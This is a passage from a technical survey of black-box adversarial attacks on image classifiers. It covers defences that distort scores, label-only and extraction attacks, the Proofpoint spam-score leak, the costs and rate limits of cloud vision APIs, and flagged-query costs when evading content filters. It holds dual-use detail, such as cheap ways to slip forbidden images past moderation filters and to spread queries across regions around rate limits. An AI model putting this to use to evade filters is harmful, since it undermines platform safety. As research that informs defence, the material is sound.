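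If random noise is added to the scores, the same image gets different scores when it is queried again. When an attacker compares two images, the difference in their scores may come from the change to the image or from the noise. The attacker can repeat each query and average the results, but the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

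*Random Logit Scaling* (RLS) reports tests of this kind of defence on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a cap of 10,000 queries. The Square Attack succeeded on every image without a defence, on 75.5% with noise added to the input, and on 87.8% with noise added to the logits. Both defences also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by about two percentage points, because the noise sometimes changed the predicted label. Such changes can also disrupt label-only attacks, which depend on consistent labels near the decision boundary.

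### Three defences that keep the label

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to distort scores without changing the predicted label. They differ in how they mislead the attacker.

RLS multiplies all the logits by a random number $m$, drawn anew for each query. The order of the labels stays the same, but the ratio of any two scores changes:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

For the elephant, the true ratio of the first score to the second is 7.4. The service reports a ratio of 2.7 when $m = 0.5$, about 55 when $m = 2$, and about 480 million when $m = 10$. Suppose the attacker finds a helpful change that lowers the true ratio to 7.0. If the service draws $m = 2$ for the old image and $m = 3$ for the new one, the reported ratio rises from 55 to 343, and the attacker discards the change.

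An attacker can respond by sending each image several times and averaging the scores. Against a version of the defence in which $m$ lies between 0.5 and 10, the Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 40.5% of images with one query per attempt, 55.5% with ten and 74.1% with 100. Averaging therefore recovered much of the attack's success but required many more queries. Without the defence, the attack succeeded on every image with an average of about 115 queries.

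The attacker may have a response that needs fewer queries, though the paper does not test it. The factor $m$ multiplies every difference between logits equally, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference by another. For the elephant, the logarithm of the first label's score exceeds the second's by 2.0 and the third's by 2.6. The ratio of these differences is 0.77 whatever $m$ is, and it reaches zero exactly when the first two labels have equal scores. An attacker who sees three or more scores can compute the ratio from a single query, as long as the scores have enough digits. A very large $m$ would prevent this by pushing the scores to 1 and 0, but the service would then return little more than a label.

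*Dashed Line Defense* (DLD) responds to the failure of an earlier method, AAA ("adversarial attack on attackers"), which reports scores that often make an attacker's real progress look like a setback. Both the RLS and DLD papers found that an attacker can get around this by switching direction whenever the search stalls. In the RLS paper's tests on CIFAR-10, switching direction raised the Square Attack's success rate against the stronger version of AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%.

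DLD therefore misleads the attacker in both directions. It replaces the gap between the two highest logits with one of two values, depending on which of many narrow bands the true gap falls into. The table shows the result under the paper's default settings as an attacker gradually closes the elephant's true gap of 2.0.

| True gap | Gap the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.23 |
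| 1.7 | 2.99 |
| 1.6 | 1.32 |
| 1.5 | 2.85 |
| 1.4 | 1.38 |

The attacker accepts the image with a true gap of 1.9 because the reported gap drops to 1.23. From then on, every better image appears worse until the label changes. An attacker who looks for larger gaps instead is misled in similar ways. The most effective tactic in the paper's tests was to occasionally accept an image that appeared worse, and to do so less often as the attack went on.

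The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), by Javeri and colleagues, uses the model's internals to find the direction an attacker wants to move in. It then looks for false scores, fairly close to the true ones, that indicate a different direction. The same image always gets the same false scores, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent direction differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. For small random steps, the chance of misjudging whether a step helps or harms the attack is this angle divided by 180 degrees, or about one in seven. On ImageNet, many of the angles were near 50 degrees, which raises the chance to more than one in four.

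The table shows how often the Square Attack succeeded against each defence in untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.05. The last column gives the most successful variant that the paper designed or adapted to get around the defence. The RLS row uses the version with $m$ between 0.5 and 10.

| Defence | Target | Query cap | No defence | With defence | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
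| RLS | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100% | 59.9% | 74.1% |
| DLD | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| GCD | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the targets and query caps differ. The adapted attacks on GCD are also weak evidence. They did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, and one averages the answers to repeated queries, which only wastes queries against a defence that always returns the same answer to the same input.

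### The limit set by labels

None of the three papers includes a test of a label-only attack. The RLS paper says its defence is ineffective against such attacks, and the DLD paper says its own "neither helps nor harms" in that setting. Javeri and colleagues focus on score-based attacks because they consider these generally stronger and harder to defend against.

A defence that never changes the label can't make an attack harder than it would be with labels alone, because the attacker can always ignore the scores. Leaving out label-only attacks hides this limit, so the results should be compared with those of the best label-only attack as well as with those for other distorted scores.

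Against an ImageNet ResNet-50 protected by RLS, the Square Attack succeeded on 48.5% to 59.6% of images within 10,000 queries, depending on the range of $m$. In tests by Liu and colleagues with the same architecture and perturbation limit, RayS and DPAttack succeeded on 89.5% and 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries, using only labels. The two sets of tests used different images, but RLS would not have changed any label that RayS or DPAttack received, so an attacker who suspects such a defence would do better with a label-only attack.

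Even when an attack succeeds against distorted scores, the scores may have contributed little. With $m$ between 0.5 and 1,000, successful runs of the Square Attack on the ResNet-50 averaged only 14 queries. Those images were probably so easy to attack that the random stripes or one of the first few squares was enough. If so, an attacker who saw only labels could have found the same examples by trying such patterns.

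A service that withholds its scores limits attackers to labels without extra computation. Distorting scores makes sense mainly when users need some kind of score.

### Copying a model from its labels

Hiding scores has a clearer effect on model extraction. With exact scores, the equation-solving attack by Tramèr and colleagues needs 11 queries to copy a logistic regression with ten input features. If the model returns only a yes-or-no label, each query gives at most one bit. The labels depend on only ten numbers, since multiplying all 11 parameters by the same positive factor doesn't change any label. Learning ten numbers to a precision of ten bits each takes at least 100 queries, and practical attacks need more.

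The missing factor determines how confident the model is. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore learn where the boundary between classes lies, but not how quickly the model's confidence changes on either side of it. Someone who wants to resell the model's probabilities would need that information, but a spammer trying to get messages through the filter would not.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested rounding and found that scores rounded to four or five decimals were as useful as exact ones for copying a multiclass regression. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding therefore does little to prevent this kind of copying unless it is heavy.

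Hiding scores also makes decision trees harder to copy. A decision tree sorts each input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. The leaves often have different confidence scores, so an attacker can use the score to tell which leaf an input has reached. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a new score, the attacker can reconstruct the questions. Labels alone don't identify the leaves because many leaves share the same label.

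Scores matter less to an attacker who wants a copy only to build adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues trained useful surrogates for digit recognition from a few thousand labels. Suya and colleagues point out that such a copy only needs to share the target's weaknesses, which should be easier than matching its predictions everywhere, but add that earlier methods of this kind fail on complex image classification.

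### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker has a record, such as one patient's data, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Models often give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on, so early attacks looked for unusually high scores. Some defences therefore distort the scores while keeping the predicted label, just as RLS and DLD do.

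*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can replace the confidence score with a measure of how stable the label is. One version of the attack sends slightly shifted or rotated copies of an image and counts how many keep the correct label. Another uses HopSkipJump to estimate how far the image is from the decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training examples, so a stable label or a large distance suggests that the image was in the training set.

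These attacks worked about as well as attacks that used confidence scores, but they needed several queries for each record, and many more when they measured the distance to the decision boundary. They also worked against defences that had stopped the earlier attacks by distorting the scores without removing the underlying leak. The only defences that clearly reduced the leak were two that changed the training. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, and strong regularization reduces how closely the model fits its training data.

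Even a single label can leak information about whether a record was in the training data. Suppose a model labels every training record correctly but only 80% of new ones. An attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly, and that it wasn't otherwise. The attacker is then right about all the training records and 20% of the others, or 60% of records if both kinds are equally common. Hiding the scores doesn't affect this attack because it uses only the labels.

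### Scores in email headers

A service may also reveal scores accidentally. In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that Proofpoint, a company that filters email for other organizations, included its spam scores in message headers. Most people never look at these headers, but any recipient can read them.

CVE-2019-20634, an entry in public vulnerability databases, covers versions of Proofpoint's email protection product up to 8 September 2019. According to the entry, an attacker could collect the scores the product gave to messages and train a copy of the classifier on them. The attacker could then use the copy to find which features of a message improved its score, and write malicious emails that were more likely to get through.

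The headers revealed the filter's scores as well as its decisions to block or deliver messages. A spammer who sees only the decisions, as in the study by Lowd and Meek, learns one bit from each test message. With the scores, the spammer can use even delivered messages to train a copy of the filter, then test new wordings on the copy without sending anything.

Hiding the scores would have been worthwhile here because the recipients had little use for them. It would not have fully prevented copying, since an attacker could still use whether each message arrived as a label. The case also shows that a company has to check every place where its system writes a score, including headers, logs and error messages.

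### What the extra queries are worth

Researchers who distort scores can accept most of these objections and still defend their approach. The RLS paper acknowledges that an attacker can cancel out the randomness by repeating each query often enough, but argues that the attack then needs more queries and is easier to detect. Security measures commonly work by making attacks take more effort, and an attack that needs ten times as many queries may no longer be worthwhile.

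How well this argument holds depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs one particular wrong label and can make only 10,000 queries may well fail if the service hides its scores. Hiding scores makes much less difference against untargeted attacks.

Hiding scores also protects a service less as label-only attacks improve, because attackers need fewer extra queries. A service that hid its scores in 2018 because of the factor of 234 would since have lost much of that protection.

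### What honest users lose

Withholding scores immediately harms honest users, who can no longer use them to decide when to trust a prediction and when to ask a person to check it. Hospitals, for example, may want to act only on confident predictions. A small gap between the two highest scores can also be a sign that an input is unlike anything in the training data.

Distorting scores keeps them available but can mislead the people who rely on them. In RLS with $m$ between 0.5 and 10, $m$ is greater than 1 about 95% of the time, which makes the top score too high. The elephant's true score is 0.827, but the service would report more than 0.95 in nearly nine queries out of ten. A user who sends every prediction below 0.95 to a person for review would usually accept this one without review.

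The paper measures this problem as calibration error, the average difference between the model's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, RLS raised the error from 2.7% to 4.0%, or to 4.5% with wider ranges of $m$. The average rose only modestly, probably because the network's confidence was already close to 100% on most of these images. Users most need accurate scores when confidence is lower, and RLS has more room to change the scores in those cases.

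DLD gives consistent answers but can report very different scores for nearly identical images. In the elephant example, "Indian elephant" truly gets 88% of the probability shared by the top two labels for an image with a true gap of 2.0, and 87% for an image with a gap of 1.9. The service would report 96% for the first image and 77% for the second.

GCD changes the scores more than the other defences that Javeri and colleagues compared. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes to an image's scores added up to an average of 0.58 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.11 for noise added to the input. GCD also made each prediction take about 15% longer, for legitimate users as well as attackers.

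## Query models against the prices, speed and limits of image services

Companies that sell image classification publish what their services return, what each query costs and how fast customers may send queries. We can use these details to check the assumptions behind black-box research about outputs and query budgets. Brendel and colleagues argued for studying label-only attacks because deployed systems seldom reveal scores, while Suya and colleagues consider top-k scores the most likely case for an API. The budget assumption is that queries are scarce enough to make a limit of 1,000 or 10,000 realistic.

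### What the services return

Google Cloud Vision returns a list of labels for each image. In July 2026, each label had a score from 0 to 1, according to *AnnotateImageResponse*, Google Cloud's technical description of the output. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that the service returned at most ten labels, with the number varying by image, and that Google published no full list of the several thousand possible labels. Amazon Rekognition also gives each label a confidence score. Customers can set a threshold below which predictions go to a person for review, according to the *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*.

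Both services therefore give top-k access, as Suya and colleagues expected. The varying length of the list further complicates a targeted attack, because if a label disappears, the attacker learns only that its score has fallen too low to be listed.

Google's explicit-content detector, SafeSearch, reveals less. For each of five categories, including adult content and violence, it returns one of five bands from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google uses bands so that results stay stable when it upgrades the model, but they also hide small changes in the score, and so reveal much less than the score would. They still reveal more than a yes-or-no label, because an attacker trying to move a violent image from "very likely" to "very unlikely" can see when it crosses each of the four boundaries in between.

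In 2018, Clarifai's detector of unsafe images had only two classes, so an attacker could work out both scores from the single probability it returned. Google Photos, a consumer app, showed only labels.

Suya and colleagues are therefore right about general labelling APIs, while Brendel and colleagues' argument fits consumer apps better. Developers who pay for an API often need scores to set their own thresholds, but someone searching a photo collection only needs the labels.

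### What a query costs

Google and Amazon have since charged less than Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries. In September 2025, Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images for labels, and $1.00 beyond five million images a month, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*. As of July 2026, Amazon charged $1.00 per 1,000 for the first million images in a month and $0.80 for the next four million, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*.

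The table applies these prices to query counts from tests on research models and ignores free allowances. The counts of 11,550, 49,624 and 2.7 million are the medians for the targeted attacks by Ilyas and colleagues. The figure of 20,000 is the query budget that Xu and colleagues gave their targeted label-only attacks in 2025. The figure of 131 is the average for successful runs of DPAttack.

| Attack | Queries | Clarifai, 2018 | Google, September 2025 | Amazon, July 2026 |
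|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one label (DPAttack) | 131 | $0.31 | $0.20 | $0.13 |
| Targeted, all scores | 11,550 | $28 | $17 | $12 |
| Targeted, one label (2025 budget) | 20,000 | $48 | $30 | $20 |
| Targeted, top score only | 49,624 | $119 | $74 | $50 |
| Targeted, one label (2018 attack) | 2.7 million | $6,480 | $4,050 | $2,360 |

Only the figures in the last row would deter an attacker who wanted a single image. Many papers cap attacks at 10,000 queries, which would cost $15 at Google and $10 at Amazon.

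New customers may pay nothing at first. Google offered them up to $300 in credits in October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Vision AI* page, and AWS has offered up to $200 since July 2025. At the prices above, the full credit from either company pays for 200,000 queries, enough for DPAttack to alter about 1,500 images at its average of 131 queries per image. Google also included the SafeSearch result free with every paid label query, so an attacker could track both results for the price of the label query.

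Cost matters more to attackers who need many images. At 131 queries each, 10,000 images would cost about $2,000 at Google and $1,250 at Amazon. Whether that is too much depends on what each image is worth to the attacker, which a query count doesn't measure.

These prices can also matter when the target is a website rather than the API itself. If a website checks uploads with a commercial API, an attacker who knows which API it uses can buy access, test images there, and upload only the finished image, so the website receives just one query. The attacker still has to guess which labels and thresholds the website uses.

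### How long an attack takes

Ilyas and colleagues thought that slow responses and rate limits, more than prices alone, made attacks with millions of queries impractical against commercial services. If a cloud service takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to receive an image, run the model and send back the result, an attacker who sends one query at a time needs 1.6 to 6.4 hours for 11,550 queries and 16 to 62 days for 2.7 million.

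AWS's *Improve scalability for Amazon Rekognition stateless APIs using multiple regions* describes a load test which suggests that this range is realistic. The test increased the number of simultaneous calls until Rekognition began to reject some. With a limit of 50 calls a second, this happened above 70 simultaneous calls. If the service was then running at its limit, each call took about 70 / 50 = 1.4 seconds, including time spent in the test's own software.

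An attacker can save most of this time by sending queries in parallel, up to the service's rate limit. In August 2026, Google Cloud's default limit for label detection was 1,800 images a minute, or 30 a second. Amazon Rekognition's default limits varied by operation and region in November 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, a third-party list from May 2026, put the limit for both label detection and content moderation at 50 calls a second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, and 5 in most other regions.

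| Queries | One at a time | At Google's default limit | At Amazon's default limit of 50 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 1.1 to 4.4 minutes | 4 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 11,550 | 1.6 to 6.4 hours | 6.4 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 20,000 | 2.8 to 11 hours | 11 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 49,624 | 6.9 to 28 hours | 28 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 2.7 million | 16 to 62 days | 25 hours | 15 hours |

These limits cap the rate at which a customer can send queries but not the total number. Google's default limit allows about 78 million images in a 30-day month. Google says its quotas are meant to share capacity fairly and prevent spikes in use, and customers can request higher ones.

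An attacker can also get around a single limit by splitting queries between projects or regions. Google counts usage separately for each project, a unit customers use to divide their work, although it also limits how many projects a customer can create. AWS applies its limits to each region separately, and its guide explains how to double the rate to 100 calls a second by using two regions. In the load test, this raised the number of simultaneous calls without refusals from 70 to 145. With all three of the faster regions, 2.7 million queries would take five hours. An attacker who uses several regions has to assume that they run the same version of the model.

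Google limits label detection to 1,800 images a minute, even when the images are sent in batches. One request can contain 16 images, so the separate limit of 1,800 requests a minute would by itself allow 28,800 images.

Google set the default limit for celebrity recognition at zero, so a customer has to request access before sending any images. AWS Fundamentals listed a default of 50 calls a second for the same task on Rekognition.

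### Attacks that have to wait for answers

The times at the rate limits assume that the attacker always has another query ready, which depends on the attack. The 50 queries in one NES gradient estimate don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them together. The next estimate has to wait for their results because it starts from a new image. If each round takes two seconds, the 231 rounds of the median targeted attack take 7.7 minutes, compared with 6.4 hours for the same queries sent one at a time. If each round takes half a second, Google's rate limit becomes the constraint, and the attack takes at least 6.4 minutes.

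The Square Attack can't run in parallel in this way. Each square it tries depends on whether the last one helped, so its average of 197 queries on InceptionV3 must be sent one at a time, which takes 6.6 minutes at two seconds each. NES averaged 1,735 queries in untargeted attacks on the same model, but it can send the 50 queries for each estimate together, so it waits only about 35 times, or 70 seconds in total. At Google's price, NES would cost about $2.60 and the Square Attack $0.30. An attacker in a hurry might therefore prefer NES even though it needs more queries, although it also failed much more often.

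Label-only attacks use some queries that can run in parallel and others that must run in sequence. HopSkipJump can send all the probes for one gradient estimate together, but in a binary search each query depends on the previous result. An attacker can shorten the search time by using more queries. Thirty-one evenly spaced points divide an interval into 32 parts, and querying them all at once shows which part contains the boundary. Two such rounds narrow the interval by a factor of 32 × 32 = 1,024, the same as ten binary search steps. They take 62 queries instead of ten, but the attacker waits for results only twice instead of ten times.

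These delays matter less to someone who attacks many images, because the attacks can run in parallel. If each response takes two seconds, 60 simultaneous Square Attacks would reach Google's limit of 30 images a second and finish attacking about nine images a minute on average.

### Attacks on live services

Experiments on commercial services provide more direct evidence than these calculations, but the early ones were small. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision with one photograph, of skiers, and chose "dog" as the target label. Their attack for top-k scores started from a picture of a dog. The final image could differ from the photograph of skiers by at most 0.1 in each pixel value, which is twice the limit in their ImageNet tests and equal to about 25 of the 255 brightness steps.

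The final image looked like the skiers, but Google's service gave "Dog" the highest score, 91%, ahead of "Dog Like Mammal" at 87% and "Snow" at 84%. "Skiing" was not among the nine labels shown. The attack therefore worked against an application that uses only the first label, but a search for pictures of snow would still have found the image. Ilyas and colleagues did not report how many queries the attack took. Because the experiment used only one image, it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it works.

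Brendel and colleagues had attacked Clarifai using only labels. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, used scores and reported a 95.2% success rate against it, with about 200 queries per image. At the 2018 price, 200 queries cost about $0.48, and sending them one at a time takes between 1.7 and 6.7 minutes.

The more recent attacks on live services needed even fewer queries. BASES averaged 2.9 and DPAttack used about 20. Both were untargeted, so some of their successes may not have been meaningful errors. For example, "Dog" and "Dog Like Mammal" are only four percentage points apart in Google's output for the altered ski photograph, and a change that reversed their order would count as a success.

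### Image files, resizing and rounding

Most experiments on research models pass the altered pixel values straight to the network. Someone who attacks a cloud service has to upload an image file, which the service decodes and often resizes before passing it to the model. Wu and colleagues (2025) pointed out these steps and reported lower success against cloud APIs.

Rounding can erase small changes to an image, as Debenedetti and colleagues noted. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many attacks calculate with decimals. ZOO estimates each slope from a pair of queries, changing one value by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fortieth of a brightness step. If the image starts with whole numbers, both queries round to the same file, and every estimated slope is zero.

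The settings Ilyas and colleagues used in their ImageNet tests would have had the same problem. The noise in their NES estimates was typically about 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness step. If the pixel values started as whole numbers, only about 5% of them would change after rounding, each by one full step. The noisy copies in their label-only attack moved each value by at most 0.001, so rounding would turn them all back into the same image. An attacker can avoid this by using stronger noise, but the slope estimate would be less precise.

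Rounding the final image can also undo an attack. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump end with an image just across the decision boundary, where a small change to many pixel values may restore the original label. The attacker should round each image before sending it, so that the service classifies the same image that the attacker will later use.

The Square Attack and RayS are less affected because they move pixel values by many steps at once. With a limit of 0.05, or 12.75 brightness steps, an attacker only has to round down to 12. Whole numbers even simplify the search in RayS. It moves all values by the same amount, so there are at most 256 distances to consider in each direction, and a binary search needs at most eight queries.

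JPEG compression causes a different kind of loss. It describes each small block of the image as a mixture of patterns, from coarse to fine, and stores the fine ones less precisely, so it tends to remove fine noise and keep larger patches of colour. An attacker who uses Rekognition's API directly can avoid this loss by sending PNG files, which keep every value exactly. This doesn't help against a website that converts uploads to JPEG before checking them.

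Resizing can weaken an attack in a similar way. Suppose a service shrinks an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging squares of four by four. If the attacker has moved each pixel up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the average change in a square is typically a quarter of the original size. If all 16 pixels in a square move in the same direction, the change survives in full. Coarse patterns, which already reduce the number of queries, therefore also survive resizing better. The attacker could avoid resizing by uploading a smaller image, but would have to guess the size that the model uses.

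An attack that adjusts its image after every response can compensate for some of these losses, because each response reflects the whole process, including decoding and resizing. A transfer attack that makes no queries gets no such feedback.

### How many queries companies allow

Public APIs don't cover all models in use, since many companies run models for their own products. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited participants between April and July 2023, mainly through social media, professional networks and online AI communities. They asked participants how many queries someone outside the company could send to the model.

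The table compares the answers with the number of queries that published attacks need. The counts for evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples, come from an earlier survey of 11 papers, and the counts for model extraction come from a survey of 40 papers.

| Queries | Share of participants who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
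| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that access is mostly all or nothing, and that research concentrates on a range of query limits that is rare in practice. The attacks in eight of the 11 evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 13 participants (4.8%) reported a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues recommend work on attacks that use fewer than 100 queries.

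The mismatch is smaller than it first appears because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on systems that allow more, including those without a limit. About 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries, almost two thirds of those who allowed any. The research budgets are unrealistic mainly for the 15.5% who allowed some queries but fewer than 100, and newer attacks have begun to work within those limits too. DPAttack succeeded within 50 queries on 55% of images in its ResNet-50 tests.

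The survey doesn't show whether attackers usually see scores or labels. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask about withheld confidence scores but dropped the question after trial interviews because it was too specific for participants whose models don't produce separate classes. In 7.4% of answers, outsiders could send inputs to the model but could not see its outputs, parameters or training data. Attackers with such limited access can't use score-based or label-only attacks and have to rely on transfer.

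The survey answers also cover far more than image services. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, while datasets with inputs as large as ImageNet's were uncommon. The comparison with published attacks does not account for this difference, or for whether each attack was targeted or needed scores. The survey also gives an internal tool with a few users the same weight as a public API with millions.

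Participants reported on their own systems, and some may not have known every way an outsider could reach the model. Most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The paper also reports that 48.1% of participants said outsiders could not query their model, but the table gives 36.5%, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Companies can also change their limits easily. Grosse and colleagues point out that a service with unlimited queries today could add a cap, and Google already lets customers set lower limits for individual users.

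## Monitoring, flagged queries and unequal costs

An API customer usually pays the same price for every image, whatever the model returns. On a social media platform, where each query is an upload, how the filter classifies an image can matter more than the number of uploads. A user can post hundreds of holiday photographs without trouble, but a few images that the filter classifies as pornography may get the account suspended. An attacker trying to get a forbidden image past the filter has to upload versions of that image, and the filter will flag many of them. A total query count gives flagged uploads the same weight as uploads that pass.

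### A separate cost for flagged queries

Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class. Only the model's output matters. If the filter mistakes a puppy for forbidden content, the puppy is a flagged query, and a successful adversarial example is unflagged even though any person would see that it breaks the rules. They define the cost of an attack as

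$$\text{cost} = Q_{total}\, c_0 + Q_{flagged}\, c_{flagged},$$

where $Q_{total}$ is the number of all queries and $Q_{flagged}$ the number of flagged ones. The base cost $c_0$ covers what every query costs, such as bandwidth or an API fee. The penalty cost $c_{flagged}$ covers what a flag adds, such as a slower connection, a suspension or the need for a new account. With no penalty, the formula reduces to the usual query count. With a very large penalty, only the flags matter.

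A comparison of five existing label-only attacks measured how many flags they would draw by treating each image's original label as forbidden. This is like an attacker trying to post a photograph of an elephant on a platform that bans images of elephants.

| Measure of the change | Attack | Median flagged queries | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of 10 | Opt | 4,975 | 51% |
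| Euclidean length of 10 | Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 84% |
| Euclidean length of 10 | Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 53% |
| Euclidean length of 10 | HopSkipJump | 953 | 54% |
| At most 8/255 for any value | HopSkipJump | 1,789 | 50% |
| At most 8/255 for any value | RayS | 244 | 74% |

Shares near one half are expected from attacks that work close to the decision boundary. RayS has a higher share because most of the changes it tries don't bring the boundary any closer, and each failure returns the forbidden label.

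Under each measure, the attacks rank the same by flagged queries as by total queries, but the differences between them change. Opt needed more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack but drew only 29% more flags.

Most score-based attacks would do badly by this standard. They usually start from the original image and stop as soon as the label changes, so nearly every query before the last is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that a security filter would return scores. A transfer attack that submits only a finished image risks a single flag, but an attacker who first trains a surrogate on the target's labels has to submit forbidden examples for labelling.

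### A test on a commercial image filter

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial filter for nudity and adult content. The filter returns a score from 1 ("highly unlikely") to 5 ("highly likely"), and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. To avoid collecting new explicit pictures, they used 200 ImageNet images that another filter had confidently rated as explicit.

One version of the RayS attack is designed to have fewer queries flagged, but it needs more queries in total. To reduce the median change to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the redesigned version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Changes of this size are noticeable but leave the image's content recognizable.

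The redesigned attack uses 38% more queries in total. The next table shows the cost of both attacks under the cost formula, with the base cost set to 1.

| Penalty for each flag | Cost of ordinary RayS | Cost of redesigned RayS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 311 |
| 1 | 397 | 390 |
| 10 | 1,945 | 1,101 |
| 1,000 | 172,225 | 79,311 |

The redesigned attack makes 86 more queries than the original but triggers 93 fewer flags, so it is cheaper if a flag costs at least about as much as a query. At Google's 2025 price for labelling, the 86 extra queries would cost 13 cents.

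The company behind the filter imposed no penalties, because its customers send it explicit images in normal use. To estimate how flags would affect an attacker on a service that does impose penalties, Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that an attacker could use each account for seven violations. Ordinary RayS would then need about 25 accounts (172 / 7) for one image, and the redesigned version would need about 12 (79 / 7).

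The figure of seven comes from Meta's rules as of October 2023. The seventh violation brought a one-day ban on posting, the tenth brought a 30-day ban, and further violations could lead to the loss of the account. The estimates of 25 and 12 assume that the attacker abandons each account at the first restriction, although the attacker could have resumed posting from it after a day.

Newer attacks that need fewer queries probably draw fewer flags too. DPAttack, which builds on RayS, needs a median of 36 queries on a ResNet-50. If it has the same share of flagged queries as RayS, about 27 of those would be flagged, enough to use up four accounts on the same assumption.

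### How large the penalty has to be

Redesigning an attack to replace flagged queries with unflagged ones is worthwhile only if the penalty for flagged queries is large enough. In October 2023, Facebook let users put up to 1,000 photographs in an album, and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. Twitter suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which Debenedetti and colleagues guessed to mean five to ten. They concluded that one account could probably make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. This is a rough estimate for two platforms at one time, since companies change their rules and say little about how their filters work.

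The next table starts from the median query counts for ImageNet in Debenedetti and colleagues and applies the reductions and increases they report. The last column gives the penalty, as a multiple of the base cost, at which the redesigned attack costs the same as the original. This penalty can be compared with the ratio above.

| Attack | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries | Break-even penalty |
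|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 → 103 | 84 → 290 | 0.4 |
| Opt | 4,975 → 686 | 4,756 → 1.7 million | 390 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 → 610 | 799 → 1.1 million | 3,300 |

The redesign of RayS benefits the attacker almost regardless of the penalty for flagged queries. One variant made 44% fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones than the original.

The case for redesign is much weaker for attacks that limit Euclidean length. Ordinary HopSkipJump draws 953 flags in fewer than 2,000 queries. Redesigned Opt compares well with ordinary Opt, but it is cheaper than ordinary HopSkipJump only if a flag costs about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary query. For redesigned HopSkipJump, the break-even penalty is 3,300. Both figures fall within the estimated range of 1,000 to 10,000, so it is unclear whether either redesign would save anything. Debenedetti and colleagues think that attacks of this kind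 may not be cost-effective against real security systems.

### Unflagged queries are not free

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object to counting only flagged queries. They estimate that the redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a platform closes an account after ten violations, the 100 flags use up ten accounts. X (formerly Twitter) allowed 2,400 posts a day when they checked in 2024, so a million posts take 1,000,000 / 2,400 ≈ 417 account-days. They count this as roughly 400 more accounts, assuming the attacker opens a new one whenever an account reaches its daily limit.

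How serious this objection is depends on how long the attacker can wait. Ten accounts posting at the limit every day would make a million posts in about 42 days, so the attacker needs 400 accounts only if the attack must finish in a single day. The original figures for HopSkipJump also imply fewer unflagged queries per flag, about 1.1 million for 610 flags. At the same limits, the flags would use up 61 accounts, and the posts would take about 470 account-days, or eight days for 61 accounts. The objection holds for an attacker in a hurry, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves assumed that an attack should take no more than a few days.

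Salmani and colleagues therefore adapt attacks to the ratio between the two costs. They set the cost of an unflagged query to 1 and the cost of a flagged one to $c^*$, which equals $1 + c_{flagged}/c_0$ in the earlier notation. Ordinary attacks are in effect designed for $c^* = 1$, and the redesigned attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues for an infinite $c^*$. The new framework works for any value of $c^*$ and adjusts the balance between flagged and unflagged queries to match.

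Their main experiment fixes the total cost and measures how small a change each attack achieves. The table gives the median Euclidean length of the change for HopSkipJump on one of the two networks they compared. The third column shows roughly how many queries each budget allows if half of an ordinary attack's queries are flagged.

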